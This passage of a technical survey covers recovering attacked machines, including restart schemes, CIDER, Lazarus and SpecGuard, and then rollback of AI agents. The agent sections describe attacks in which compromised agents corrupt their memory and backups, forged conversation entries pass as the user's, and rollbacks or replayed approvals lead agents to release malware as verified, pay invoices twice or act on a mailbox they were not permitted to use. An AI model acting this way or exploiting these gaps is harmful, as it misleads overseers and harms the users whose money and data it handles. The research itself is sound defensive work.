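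At exactly that distance, the attacker may have no time in control. At 100 meters from the wall, the car can tolerate wrong commands for about 4.4 seconds. The restart takes 2 of those seconds, so the timer has to go off within 2.4 seconds. The primary controller would then drive for little more than half the time, which isn't much use. Brakes that engage automatically whenever commands stop would help a great deal, because the car would slow down during the restart instead of speeding up.

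### A helicopter and a warehouse

Abdi and colleagues tried the method on a fast system, a real laboratory helicopter with two motors, and on a slow one, a simulated warehouse connected to a real controller board.

| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | rotors must not hit the surface below | 20 to 30 °C |
| Longest safe time before a restart | 1.23 seconds | 6,235 seconds |
| Duration of a restart | 0.39 seconds, measured | 10 seconds, assumed |
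| Share of time under the primary controller | 64.3% | 99.9% |

The shares in the last row are averages over many states, with more weight on those where the system normally operates.

In one attack on the helicopter, the attacker stopped the control program at a random moment. In another, the attacker fed the program false sensor values. In the third and harshest, the attacker switched off the motors as soon as each isolated interval ended. The helicopter never hit the surface, but under the harshest attack it made no progress because the computer spent most of its time restarting or recovering. In the warehouse test, it was 45 °C outside and 25 °C inside when the attacker turned on both heaters. The computer restarted before the room reached 30 °C, and the fallback cooled it down.

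Four attacks can show that the parts work together and that the calculated times were not too long in those cases. The claim that no attack can succeed comes from the theorem, which holds only if the model of the machine is correct. The warehouse model, for example, assumes that the mass of air is constant and that heat moves only by conduction. An open loading door on a hot day violates both assumptions, and the safe time of an hour and three quarters may then be much too long.

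Restarting also does not fix the vulnerability, so the attacker can exploit it again. To make this harder, Abdi and colleagues randomize the order in which the computer creates and runs its tasks.

They also analyze a cheaper variant that restarts at fixed intervals without calculating a safe time. If an attacker has a probability P of causing damage within one interval, the probability after k intervals is

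1 − (1 − P)ᵏ

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding within an hour and a 60% chance within a day. Hourly restarts reduce the daily figure to 21%. But if the chances are 10% within an hour and only 30% within a day, hourly restarts raise the daily figure to 92%. Both results are calculated as if each restart gave the attack a fresh attempt with the same chance of success as the first. They are too pessimistic if an attack that has failed once will fail again, but they show that frequent restarts protect mainly against slow attacks.

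### Forcing a device to run chosen code

An operator with thousands of devices has to be able to install a program that fixes a security hole, even while an attacker controls the devices. *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber and colleagues, 2019) named and defined this ability. A central server, called the hub, *dominates* a device if it can force the device, within a limited time, to run any code the hub chooses. For traffic lights, the limit might be an hour, and the code might be corrected firmware or just a program that flashes the red lights.

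Dominance is stronger than attestation because the hub can replace the software as well as identify it. Xu and colleagues built CIDER, a system that achieves dominance in three ways.

*Gated boot* runs immediately after every restart and checks whether the hub currently approves the device's firmware. If so, the firmware starts. Otherwise, gated boot first downloads and installs an approved version. Neither secure boot nor measured boot would repair the device.

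A *latch* is a protection that software can switch on but only a restart can switch off. Before CIDER starts the firmware, it latches its own code against changes and its secret key against reading. The firmware then has unrestricted access to the rest of the device.

An *authenticated watchdog timer* takes back control of a device when its firmware does not release it. An ordinary watchdog restarts a device when the software stops resetting the timer. This handles crashes, but malicious software can prevent the restart by continuing to reset the timer. The authenticated version resets only when it receives a ticket that the hub has signed and that contains the timer's latest nonce. When the hub stops issuing tickets, the timer runs out, the device restarts and gated boot installs the firmware the hub has chosen.

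Contacting the hub at every start would be slow, so the running firmware can fetch a ticket for the next start in advance. But if an attacker takes over after the firmware has fetched the ticket, the compromised firmware survives one more restart. The hub can compensate by shortening the watchdog timeout.

Gated boot also needs networking code, which is large and exposed to attack. CIDER treats this code as untrusted and latches everything else before running it. An attacker who knows of a vulnerability in the code could still take it over after every restart, until the network operator blocks the attack long enough for the device to receive a corrected version.

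### What CIDER costs

Xu and colleagues installed CIDER on three boards and measured how long, in seconds, each took to begin running the firmware.

| Board | Price | Without CIDER | Ticket ready | No ticket | New firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HummingBoard Edge | $240 | 0.98 | 1.25 | 6.42 | 15.6 |
| Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 | $35, plus a $120 base board | 1.25 | 1.73 | 8.61 | 20.8 |
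| Nucleo-L476RG | $15 | 0.01 | 4.35 | 17.5 | 30.2 |

The firmware patch in this test was only 4 kilobytes, and a larger one would take longer. Once the device was running, fetching a ticket every minute slowed its programs by 0.28% to 0.64%. Fetching one every five minutes slowed them by at most 0.16%.

These delays hardly matter for a water pump, because the level in the tank rises by little more than a centimeter in 15.6 seconds. If the car had to wait that long with its accelerator stuck, it would need almost 570 meters to stop. A vehicle therefore needs a second controller that is already running, and can use CIDER only to repair the first.

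The Raspberry Pi also needed rewiring. Restarting its processor didn't reset the memory chip, so the latches would have stayed closed permanently. Xu and colleagues soldered on a wire to fix this. On the HummingBoard, software could reset the memory chip without restarting the processor, and so open the latch. CIDER prevents this by locking the chip with a secret number. A buyer who chooses a board because its data sheet mentions write protection could easily miss either fault.

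CIDER relies on about 23,000 lines of trusted code. Most of it is hardware setup, drivers and networking, and only the cryptographic library has a formal proof. Xu and colleagues argue that a bug becomes a vulnerability only if an attacker can influence the conditions under which the code runs. CIDER's main code runs right after a restart, before any untrusted program, and rejects tickets and updates that lack a valid signature. This is a good argument, but their evaluation didn't test it, because it measured only compatibility, start-up time and overhead and included no attacks.

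CIDER also doesn't detect attacks. An administrator has to notice one and prepare the new firmware, which will often take much longer than the restart.

### What Lazarus changed

The watchdog in the CIDER tests was a separate board with its own processor. Many connected devices run on a microcontroller that costs a few dollars or less, and such a watchdog would be about as complex as the device it protects. *The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) therefore moved the watchdog and the latches into software that runs in TrustZone, a part of newer ARM processors that other programs on the chip can't access.

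Lazarus still uses the chip's ordinary watchdog timer, which can run for a few minutes at most. Shortly before the timer expires, it alerts the protected software, which resets it a fixed number of times and then lets it restart the device. A one-minute timer with ten resets gives the hub about ten minutes to send the next ticket.

Lazarus also deals with attackers who would rather destroy a device than use it. Flash memory wears out after many writes, so malicious software can ruin it by writing continuously. Malicious software can also put the processor into a deep sleep in which the watchdog stops. In Lazarus, other programs can write to flash, change the power mode or access the watchdog only through the protected software, which limits the number of writes, blocks the dangerous sleep modes, and can restart the device when it detects misuse.

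Lazarus also changes how the hub identifies a device. Under DICE, a device's keys depend on its first program, so the hub doesn't recognize a device with updated recovery code. Lazarus gives every device an additional secret, which is shared with the hub when the operator sets up the device. The device combines this secret with the hash of its recovery code to produce a key, and the hub calculates the same key from its own records. A matching answer shows that this is the same device and that the update is in place.

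Huber and colleagues built their prototype on a chip with a 96 MHz processor and 320 kilobytes of working memory. The existing operating system needed only one extra task and a few changed library functions. Lazarus itself has fewer than 5,000 lines of code in the protected area. Its downloader and the cryptographic and hardware libraries bring the total to about 17,000, including library code that the prototype never runs. The reduction from CIDER's 23,000 lines is thus smaller than the 5,000-line figure suggests.

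Xu and colleagues designed CIDER to avoid running trusted and untrusted code at the same time, because the isolation between them has often failed. Lazarus gives up this protection in exchange for cheaper hardware, and its watchdog software shares a processor with whatever the attacker is running. Huber and colleagues point out that this software holds no secrets, so an attacker can't steal any by observing it. A bug that let the attacker stop the watchdog would still be serious.

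### Recovery turns out to have conditions

Al Atiiq and Gehrmann (2024) showed in *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* that neither system recovers a device unconditionally, although both were meant to. An attacker can make devices unavailable just by manipulating the tickets. Worse, an attacker who finds a weakness in the trusted firmware can prevent recovery.

Both designs openly assumed that their core code has no exploitable bugs, and the weakness in the firmware contradicts that assumption. Their "unconditional" recovery had always depended on this code as its root of trust. The ticket attack is more troubling because it needs no such bug. Without valid tickets, the device keeps restarting, as the pump's fallback does under a watchdog when the network is down. In Al Atiiq and Gehrmann's evaluation, a device with Lazarus was available only 1.66% of the time during a network attack,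 or about 24 minutes a day.

The repair uses the same hardware as Lazarus and adds two startup modes. One checks whether a network problem or an attack on the running software caused the disruption. The other starts a minimal program that keeps the device usable while the attack continues. Availability rose to 99.95%, which leaves about 43 seconds of downtime a day.

That figure counts time in the minimal program as uptime. This is fair for the water pump if the minimal program contains the start-and-stop rule, since the town would have water throughout. An air-quality sensor whose only job is to send data would still be useless. Xu and colleagues had already suggested a similar latched "safe mode", in which an elevator keeps running with its network connection off. The experiment suggests that a device that depends on tickets should have such a mode from the start.

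Recovery gets harder when several companies share a device. Röckl, Protsenko and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced System Resiliency Based on Virtualization Techniques for IoT Devices*, put each company's software in a separate virtual machine. Each company can force a restart of its own part as long as the owner's hub cooperates, and the owner can recover the whole device. But the prototype relies on about 600,000 lines of trusted code, not counting the program that runs the virtual machines. That is about 26 times as many as CIDER. Röckl and colleagues say that remote recovery is no longer possible if an attacker compromises the trusted code.

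### Checking the controller from inside the processor

A restart takes too long for a car that is already braking. *CyFence*, the design for industrial controllers that detected a changed gain after 0.4 seconds, also uses TrustZone, but it switches controllers without restarting. The protected area receives the sensor readings first, stores the correct settings and checks the result of every control step. The controller stays outside this area, so engineers can update it without changing the trusted code.

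The check requires the controlled quantity to stay within

target ± e^(−ωξt)

where t is the time since the maneuver began, and ω and ξ describe how quickly the intact system responds and how well it damps oscillations. The allowed error therefore shrinks as time passes.

The test case was a simulated anti-lock braking system designed to keep the wheels' slip at 0.12. An attacker replaced this target while the car braked from 35 m/s to 5 m/s.

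| Attacker's target | Detected after | Distance without the check | Distance with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | – | 62.87 m | 62.87 m |
| 0.1 | 0.88 s | 63.63 m | 63.56 m |
| 0.5 | 0.29 s | 71.87 m | 64.20 m |
| 0.9 | 0.18 s | 90.68 m | 63.87 m |

With the check in place, the strongest attack is no longer the most harmful. A target of 0.5 adds 1.32 meters, while a target of 0.9 adds only 0.99, because the check detects the larger change sooner. An attacker who knew about the check would look for the value that does the most damage before detection, and three simulated values are too few to estimate that damage.

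On a real microcontroller, the check and the transitions in and out of the protected area took 0.5 milliseconds per control step, or 0.027 milliseconds with a table of precomputed values. The brakes need a new command every 5 milliseconds, so both versions are fast enough.

False alarms could be a greater problem than computing time. The allowed error in the formula shrinks toward zero, so ordinary sensor noise would eventually exceed it unless the designer adds a margin. *CyFence* states that its bounds leave out model uncertainty, and it gives no false alarm rate. The design also assumes that data from the car's other sensors are trustworthy. The shorter distances depend on having a second, unaltered controller to switch to.

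### Restarting a controller while the vehicle is moving

With two computers, one can drive while the other restarts. But in *Sensor Data Transplantation for Redundant Hardware Switchover in Micro Autonomous Vehicles*, Lemieux-Mack, Leach and Angstadt used a small rover whose software could start only when the vehicle was standing still, because it needed time to work out its position, speed and orientation from noisy sensors. After switching to its fallback, such a rover would have to stop before it could return to its primary controller, perhaps on a slope or in front of an attacker.

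The fallback already has a good estimate of all these quantities, so Lemieux-Mack and colleagues copy the estimate to the primary controller as it starts. One sensor must be stationary during calibration, so they calibrate it before the mission and store the result.

When the rover was parked, copying the complete estimate reduced the average starting time from 39.1 to 21.5 seconds, over 100 trials of each method. When the rover was driving in a circle, the original software couldn't start, but the new method worked in 19 of 20 trials. An unrelated hardware fault caused the one failure. The copied estimate doesn't have to be exact. After Lemieux-Mack and colleagues moved the rover by up to 6 meters or turned it by 90 degrees, starting still took about 20 seconds.

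They also planted 13 faults in the primary controller, including memory errors, an endless loop and a calculation error. Each time, the fallback took control in less than 10 milliseconds, without a visible change in speed or direction.

Giving control back takes far longer. In the moving tests, startup typically took 25 to 30 seconds, and a glitch in the sensor data sometimes made it much longer. Before startup, an automatic repair program has to find a correction and rebuild the software. The fallback must be able to drive throughout repair and startup, but a simple program that circles or heads for a known safe place may be enough.

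The fallback passes the estimate to the primary controller, so nothing from the compromised software carries over. The check for returning authority is weaker. The fallback hands over control when the repaired controller signals that it is ready, but that signal shows only that the software has started, not that the repair has removed the fault. The monitor therefore has to be able to take control away again.

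### When the sensors are under attack

Restart-based protection depends on accurate sensor readings. If a false GPS signal makes the car's computer calculate the distance to the wall as 100 meters when it is only 60, the computer sets the timer to 2.4 seconds, as calculated above. With the worst possible commands, the car travels about 64 meters before the restart is complete, so it hits the wall even though every part of the system has worked as intended.

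Zhang, Burbano and colleagues point out in *Fast Attack Recovery for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* that the false signals in a sensor attack may continue after a restart. Other recovery methods replace the attacked sensor's readings with a model's predictions, or switch to a backup controller that plans a way to safety.

Backup controllers can come with guarantees, but these assume a known limit on noise and disturbances. If the limit is high, the controller may find no plan that works in every case and so produce none. Zhang and colleagues' method instead chooses the plan most likely to reach a safe area, such as the shoulder of a road, in time, and updates it at every step. This method always produces a plan, but even the best one may be unlikely to succeed. It also needs a detector to trigger recovery and an intact recovery controller to carry out the plan.

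A recovery method that prevents a crash may still let a drone violate its flight limits. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) tested an earlier recovery method on a simulated drone instructed to fly at 30 meters and never below 25. When they falsified its gyroscope readings, the drone dived, recovered and continued at 15 meters. In a test with false GPS data, the same method prevented a crash but let the drone leave its permitted area. In a city, either result could lead to a collision with a building.

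SpecGuard uses a neural network that learned in simulation to follow twelve rules on matters such as altitude, speed, distance from obstacles and permitted areas. Its training score is graded by how well it follows each rule. Even without attacks, networks trained with a simple pass or fail for each rule had a violation rate of about 25% on 500 missions, while those trained with graded scores broke no rules. A second round of training pits the network against a program that learns to attack it. When a detector reports an attack, SpecGuard replaces the affected sensor's data with an estimate from earlier, trustworthy readings.

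Dash and colleagues compared SpecGuard with five earlier methods in simulation. The violation rate is the share of the attacker's intended violations that occurred.

| | Five earlier methods | SpecGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, obvious attacks | 67–79% | 13.5% |
| Missions completed, obvious attacks | 38–46% | 92.1% |
| Violation rate, stealthy attacks | 70–90% | 14.8% |
| Missions completed, stealthy attacks | 17–43% | 90.4% |

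Most failures of the earlier methods were collisions. SpecGuard had no collisions, even in the missions it didn't complete. But the comparison favors a method built to finish the mission, because a mission counts as a success only if the vehicle gets within 5 meters of its destination. A drone that landed safely halfway would count as a failure, although a safe landing would be a good result for many fallbacks.

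Dash and colleagues also flew a real drone and drove a real rover on 20 missions each. The drone completed 90% of its missions and the rover all of them, without collisions. The rover's 20 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The false readings came from code added to the vehicles' own software, and each attack affected only one sensor.

SpecGuard is a learned program used where the Simplex architecture would use a verified one. Nobody has proved that it will follow its rules in situations missing from its training. Checking each plan before the machine carries it out, as the Black-Box Simplex architecture does, could reduce this risk. But the check relies on data about the machine's position, which the attacker has falsified.

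Each of these experiments rules out an attack that another one tests. Abdi and colleagues let the attacker control all the software but none of the sensors, while Dash and colleagues allow one false sensor and place SpecGuard in a part of the computer that the attacker can't reach. CIDER can force new software onto a compromised device, but it was tested on boards that weren't controlling a moving machine. None of the groups ran the whole sequence on one machine: an attested fallback taking over while the machine is moving, a forced repair of the primary controller, and a return of authority based on evidence that the repair had worked.

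## Controlled experiments on restoring AI agents

Suppose the water utility also uses an AI agent to check suppliers' invoices and pay them. If the agent exceeds its authority bounds, the utility can stop it, go back to a checkpoint and let it continue from there. For the pump's fallback, going back means reloading a program and its settings. The agent's state is spread over at least five places:

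- the conversation, including the agent's plan and the step it has reached;
- the files it is working on and the programs it has started;
- its memory, standing instructions and configuration, some of which it edits itself;
- its permissions, such as a manager's approval of one payment;
- outside services, such as the bank and the suppliers' mailboxes.

A rollback does not undo the agent's effects outside the system, such as a payment the bank has already made or an email the supplier has already received.

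*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* names two further differences from ordinary software. Ordinary software can repeat a failed request exactly, so the receiving service can recognize the duplicate, but an agent's language model writes the request again, and the new version may differ. An item in the agent's memory can also be false but intact, and so pass every integrity check.

The same study examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. The typical error entered 18% of the way through a run, and the typical gap before it became visible was 67% of the run, so the newest checkpoint would often have contained the error. These figures are a language model's judgments from the logs, and nobody tested them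 by restoring the agents.

Undoing an agent's effects on the outside world is the least developed kind of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, distinguishes reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing something that has already happened, such as a payment. Rollback was the rarest capability in the systems surveyed, and undoing past events was the rarest of the three kinds. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with operating systems and found that agents had no counterpart for 65 of 116 textbook mechanisms. One of the missing mechanisms is the transaction, which completes all of a group of changes or none.

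### Backups the agent can reach

An agent on a user's own computer often keeps its memory, instructions and configuration in ordinary files, some of which it must change to do its job. An attacker who takes over the agent can change those files with the agent's permissions. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested how well operating-system tools handle such attacks, using a small agent modeled on the open-source assistant OpenClaw.

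In each recovery test, they took a backup, made one legitimate update, ran the attack and tried to restore the backup.

| Attack | Backup in the agent's own account | Backup in a separate account |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupts the agent's files | restored | restored |
| Also destroys any backups it can reach | lost | restored |

This follows from ordinary file permissions, so a few trials are enough to establish it. Chen and colleagues also tested protected backups against eight different corruptions. Each time, the restored files matched the originals byte for byte and passed a separate health check.

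Saved conversations need the same protection. In their comparison with operating systems, Li and colleagues added a forged entry to the saved conversations of three coding agents. When resumed, all three agents loaded the entry as if the user had written it.

Every successful restore also removed the legitimate update that Chen and colleagues had made after the backup. The experiment was designed to produce that loss, so they estimated typical losses separately by counting changes in 236 normal sessions. On average, a session changed about one item of the agent's own state, with averages of 0.15 items for coding sessions and 2.09 for operations sessions. Restoring an agent to its state at the start of a session would therefore lose about two updates for an operations agent and none for most coding agents. The loss over ten sessions could be less than ten times as large, because an agent may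 change the same item repeatedly.

Chen and colleagues chose the recovery point in advance, which an operator can't do. A recent backup may already contain the corruption, and an older one discards more legitimate work. If the corruption persists once it appears, someone who can recognize it can find the last clean copy among 30 daily backups by inspecting about five, halving the range each time. Recognizing the corruption is harder, because a malicious change to a memory file can look like any other note.

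Automatic detectors didn't reliably distinguish attacks from normal sessions. A file integrity checker flagged 52 of 55 attacks, but also all 32 normal sessions in which the agent had changed its own state. The two most selective detectors raised false alarms in only 3 of 60 normal sessions, but they could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks and missed at least eight of those.

Locking the files doesn't help either if the agent is supposed to learn. Chen and colleagues tested five locking methods against six ways of changing the memory file. Three of the methods blocked all six, but they also blocked an approved update. The researchers suggest sending updates through a trusted program that decides which ones to accept, but that program would still have to recognize a bad update.

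### A scan result that outlives the clean files

Restoring an intact backup can still leave an agent with a dangerous mix of old and new state. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that removes malware from a software project, scans the result and prepares it for release. The rollback tool saves the project files just before the cleanup, but it doesn't fully reset the agent's conversation, which contains the scan result. A rollback can therefore bring back the malware while the agent still has the scan result for the cleaned files.

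| Moment | Project files | Scan result |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | infected | none |
| After the cleanup | clean | none |
| After the scan | clean | passed |
| After the rollback | infected | passed |

The case in the last row could not have occurred without the rollback. The files are exact copies of what the tool saved, and the scan result is genuine, but it came from scanning other files. An agent that relies on that result will release the malware as verified software.

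Wu and colleagues call the missing property *execution continuity*. Whatever the agent carries across a rollback that matters for security, including decisions, assumptions and effects, has to fit together as it could have in one uninterrupted run. They demonstrated three violations:

- Hermes, a general-purpose agent, released an infected project as verified.
- Cline, a coding agent, set up mail forwarding on a real mailbox when the user had allowed it only for a test mailbox.
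- An agent built with LangGraph, a library for agent workflows, paid an invoice twice under one approval.

In none of the three did the attacker alter a checkpoint, so checking the checkpoint's hash or signature would not have helped.

Some recovery methods carry information across a rollback so that the agent doesn't repeat its mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the conversation and the environment together but keeps a memory of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that *AgentRewind* doesn't explicitly model whether the retained information is still valid, and treats what to keep as a separate decision. For example, "the last cleanup broke the build" is worth keeping after a rollback, but "the files are clean" isn't, because it may no longer be true.

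### How often restored agents lose continuity

Wu and colleagues distinguish five failures:

1. Missing state. The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs, and that part stays newer or falls back to something older. The scan result is an example.

2. Mixed moments. The checkpoint contains all the parts, but they come from different points in the run, such as a conversation from after a test and files from before the repair.

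3. Changed surroundings. The restored state relies on an outside fact that is no longer true. An agent with an old list of recipients might send confidential documents to someone who has left the company.

4. Different replay. The agent repeats a step and gets a different result, while an approval or check from the first attempt still counts. Repeated rollbacks also give a bad result more chances to pass. If a random selection of tests catches a fault 80% of the time, the fault gets through a single attempt with a probability of 20%, but through at least one of five attempts with a probability of 67%.

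5. Forgotten effect. The agent has done something in the outside world, and the rollback removes its record of having done it.

To measure how common these failures are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five frameworks, or 1,735 runs in all, and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run. The table gives the share of runs with each failure.

| Framework | What a rollback restores | Missing state | Mixed moments | Changed surroundings | Different replay | Forgotten effect |
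|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | workflow state | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | workflow state | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | project files, last turn of the conversation | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | project files, task history or both | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | a whole sandbox, with files and memory | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All runs | | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

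E2B saves files and running programs at the same instant, which explains the two zeros. LangGraph and CrewAI avoid combining state from different moments because they save their own state together, but they leave out the project files. Hermes and Cline save the files but can restore them to a different point in time than the conversation.

The table doesn't rank the frameworks by safety, because they save checkpoints at different times. CrewAI may have avoided failures from changed surroundings only because it saved its checkpoints before the agent had learned anything about those surroundings. The definition of failure is also broad, covering any mismatch that could change the task's outcome. Wu and colleagues built attacks for 30 of the failures they found, and all 30 worked, but the attacks assumed that the agent was following an attacker's instructions.

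The low figures for forgotten effects are the least informative, because few of the benchmark tasks did anything lasting outside the test computer. Wu and colleagues therefore built 96 workflows around payments, messages and changes to online resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of it. The restored agent usually repeated the action if it had acted before recording, and usually skipped an action it had never taken if it had recorded first. Acting first failed in 90 workflows and recording first failed in 93, so changing the order doesn't solve the problem.

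### Repeated payments and revived approvals

Banks and other services often detect duplicate requests by a reference number that the sender attaches to each one. This works when a program saves the number and reuses it to repeat a request. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the sender is an AI agent, using the command-line tool Claude Code with the language model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank.

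In all ten trials with a restore, the agent made up a new reference number afterward and the bank accepted the payment as a new one. This happened in none of the ten trials without a restore. With only ten restore trials, the true rate could be as low as about 74%, which is still far too high for payments. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated or leftover tool effects for all twelve agent frameworks they surveyed, none of which ensured that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

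Rolling back an agent can also restore a permission it has already used. Suppose a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. A dishonest employee then restores the agent to its state before the deletion, when the approval was still unused, and directs it to delete another customer's data. In two trials, a service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every second use.

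The list works because it is outside the part that rolls back. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring an agent's environment, lets users, the surrounding software and the agent itself start a recovery. That is convenient for exploring different solutions, but anyone who can rewind an agent can also try to use its approvals twice, which affects who should be able to start a rollback.

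An approval can be used more than once even without a rollback. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested what happens when several processes resume the same paused run at once, as may happen when a server retries a request. In 36 of 40 configurations, the approved action ran once for every process, and in the other four it ran almost as often. A repair that records the approval as used in shared storage before any step runs allowed only one process to proceed and blocked the rest.

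Developers can't rely on the documentation to know which work an agent will repeat. Khan found that CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated completed steps with outside effects after a run was restored, although CrewAI's documentation says this doesn't happen. LangGraph 1.2.9 avoided repetition after a pause for approval but not after a forced crash. Khan proposes six properties that a framework should have when resuming a run, including that no effect happens twice and that each approval counts once. Khan formally proved that a reference model satisfies all six, so the properties don't conflict.

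### The newest state and the newest supported state

A checkpoint may be a bad place to resume from even if all its parts are consistent with each other. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhihui Zhang and Wei Liu give the example of an agent that edits a document. Version A has passed its checks. The agent then saves version B, which fails a check. When a tool call later fails, going back to the newest checkpoint restores B, the version that failed its check.

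If S is the set of saved states, the two candidates are

newest saved state = the latest b in S
newest supported state = the latest b in S that the evidence supports now

The word "now" matters because an approval can expire and a policy can change after the system saves a state. The permission that Zhang and Liu require before a task continues covers a pair, consisting of a state b and an action r:

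P = {(b, r) : the evidence supports b, and the rules allow r from b}

If a tool call may already have changed something outside the system, repeating it can be too risky even if version A is still a good document. When P is empty, the system must withhold permission to continue.

In four scripted challenges, the rules excluded the newest checkpoint. In all four, a method that always restores the newest checkpoint chose the excluded one, while the method that restores the newest supported checkpoint chose correctly. Both methods restored their chosen checkpoint exactly and ended with an acceptable result.

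Zhang and Liu repeated the comparison in 20 pairs of runs, with real files and with documents written by a language model. Within each pair, both methods started from the same two versions.

| | Newest saved | Newest supported |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a permitted version | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Restored it exactly | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Acceptable final document | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The first row follows from the rules and the way Zhang and Liu built the cases. The last row is the useful result, because testing only the final document would not have revealed the wrong choice. That choice matters even when the document passes the final check, which looked only for one required piece of text, such as a heading or a number. A rejected version can contain other errors that no check covers, and the repair may leave them in place.

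When the newest saved state was also supported, the two methods performed equally well, and both did better than starting over. When the eighth step failed, completing eight useful steps took 16 attempts by starting over and nine by restoring a checkpoint.

Another experiment tested whether a system stops when it should. Each of six situations came in three versions. In one, the rules required the agent to continue. In the other two, it had to stop, either because all the evidence had expired or because an unresolved outside effect ruled out every action even though a supported state existed. The system was right in all 36 runs, continuing in 12 and stopping in 24. A system that always stops would have been right in 24 runs, so such a test also needs cases in which stopping is wrong.

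These scores show that the program followed rules Zhang and Liu had supplied, but not that anyone can write good rules for an open-ended task. Separate programs restored files and enforced permissions, and no test combined them.

In another test, a tampered program widened the policy before a run. A verifier that took its copy of the policy from that program accepted the run. When the verifier used a copy made before the program started, it rejected the run, but the forbidden change had already happened and stayed in place. The expected policy, like the reference values used in attestation, must be stored where the attacker can't write.

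### Checks before the agent acts again

Zhang and Liu do not specify how a system decides that the evidence supports an action. Zabolotnii's *runtime assurance contract* includes a list of checks that must all pass, and a check with an unknown result counts as failed. A common alternative is to add up risk signals and block the action only when the total reaches a threshold.

Zabolotnii compared the rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent is about to change a file. Half of the cases contained a fault, and the rest were harmless.

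| Rule | Allowed, of 63 that it should block | Allowed, of 24 that needed a person's review | Refused, of 87 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted score, settings from a published example | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Weighted score, best settings found afterwards | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Permission check on the stated file path | 38 | 24 | 0 |

The zeros in the first row make the checks look better than they are. In the first run, seven of the 24 review cases got through, and Zabolotnii then improved the checks using the same cases.

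The published example gives three signals the weights 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and blocks at 0.6. No single signal can reach 0.6, so even a certain sign of one serious problem doesn't block the action. With the threshold at 0.25, any one signal is enough, and the score makes the same decisions as the contract. Zabolotnii proves that for yes-or-no signals the two match exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, provided each signal appears alone in some case. A score is therefore safe if nobody sets the threshold too high, and the contract removes the risk of that mistake.

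How the contract handles versions matters more for restoring an agent. An approval applies to particular versions of the context, rules, program, input and output, and a change to any of them cancels it. The full contract produced the intended decision in all 18 scripted test sequences. A variant that used only the current checks did so in 12, and one that still accepted approvals after a change did so in 13.

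In the malware case, the scan result would be tied to the hash of the clean files, so it would not count for the infected ones. The same rule would stop the dishonest employee, because the approval was for a different customer. It would not stop an invoice from being paid twice, because the rollback restores the earlier versions of the invoice, the rules and the approval, so everything matches. Only a record outside the checkpoint can show that the agent has already used the approval.

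The contract matched every label on 72 further decisions, which were labeled by two language-model sessions that were given only the policy and the events. A separately written program with the same information about versions, reviews and deadlines also matched every label, so the benefit apparently comes from keeping that information rather than from this particular design.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* tested a similar layer of checks, separate from the agent controlling a robot, in 1,000 simulated trials. Recovery succeeded in 90.7% of cases. However, after conditions had drifted, the agent still continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases with the layer and 100% without it.

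### Undoing effects, and what each remedy leaves exposed

Engineers call an action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund, a *compensating action*. Databases have used compensating actions since the 1980s, in a method called a saga. Suppose the utility's agent orders a valve, pays a deposit and books an installer. To undo this, the agent cancels the installer, asks for the deposit back and then cancels the order. It works backwards because later steps depend on earlier ones, and the supplier may not refund a deposit for an order that no longer exists.

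*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) keeps a log of the agent's actions and runs the compensating actions in reverse order without asking the language model to plan them. This avoids relying on the model's judgment just after the model has failed. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps before anyone approves the action, so a reviewer can see whether recovery is possible. This is most useful when recovery is impossible, because the reviewer can then refuse the action.

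The risk of failure grows with the number of compensating actions. If each of three actions works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three work only 86% of the time. The log also has to survive the rollback and include the last action before the crash, which is the one most likely to be missing.

Zheng and colleagues propose preventing the repetition instead. A program between the agent and its tools records each irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares every new call with the record. If a new call has the same meaning as a recorded one, the program returns the old response without repeating the action. If it differs, the program blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or tested this. A problem is likely when a supplier sends two genuine invoices for the same amount. If the comparison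 treats the second payment as a repeat, the agent will report that it has paid an invoice that is still unpaid.

| Remedy | What it prevents or repairs | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Backups in a separate account | loss of the backups | choice of a clean backup, loss of later updates |
| Snapshot of the whole machine | missing or mismatched files and memory | outside services, different results on replay |
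| Newest supported state | return to a version that failed its checks | errors that no check covers |
| Approvals tied to versions | use of a result or approval for something else | repetition of the same approved action |
| List of used approvals at the service | second use of an approval | actions that need no approval |
| One stored reference number per payment | duplicate payments | services that don't check for duplicates |
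| Comparison of new calls with a log | repeated calls, even if reworded | calls that the second model misjudges |
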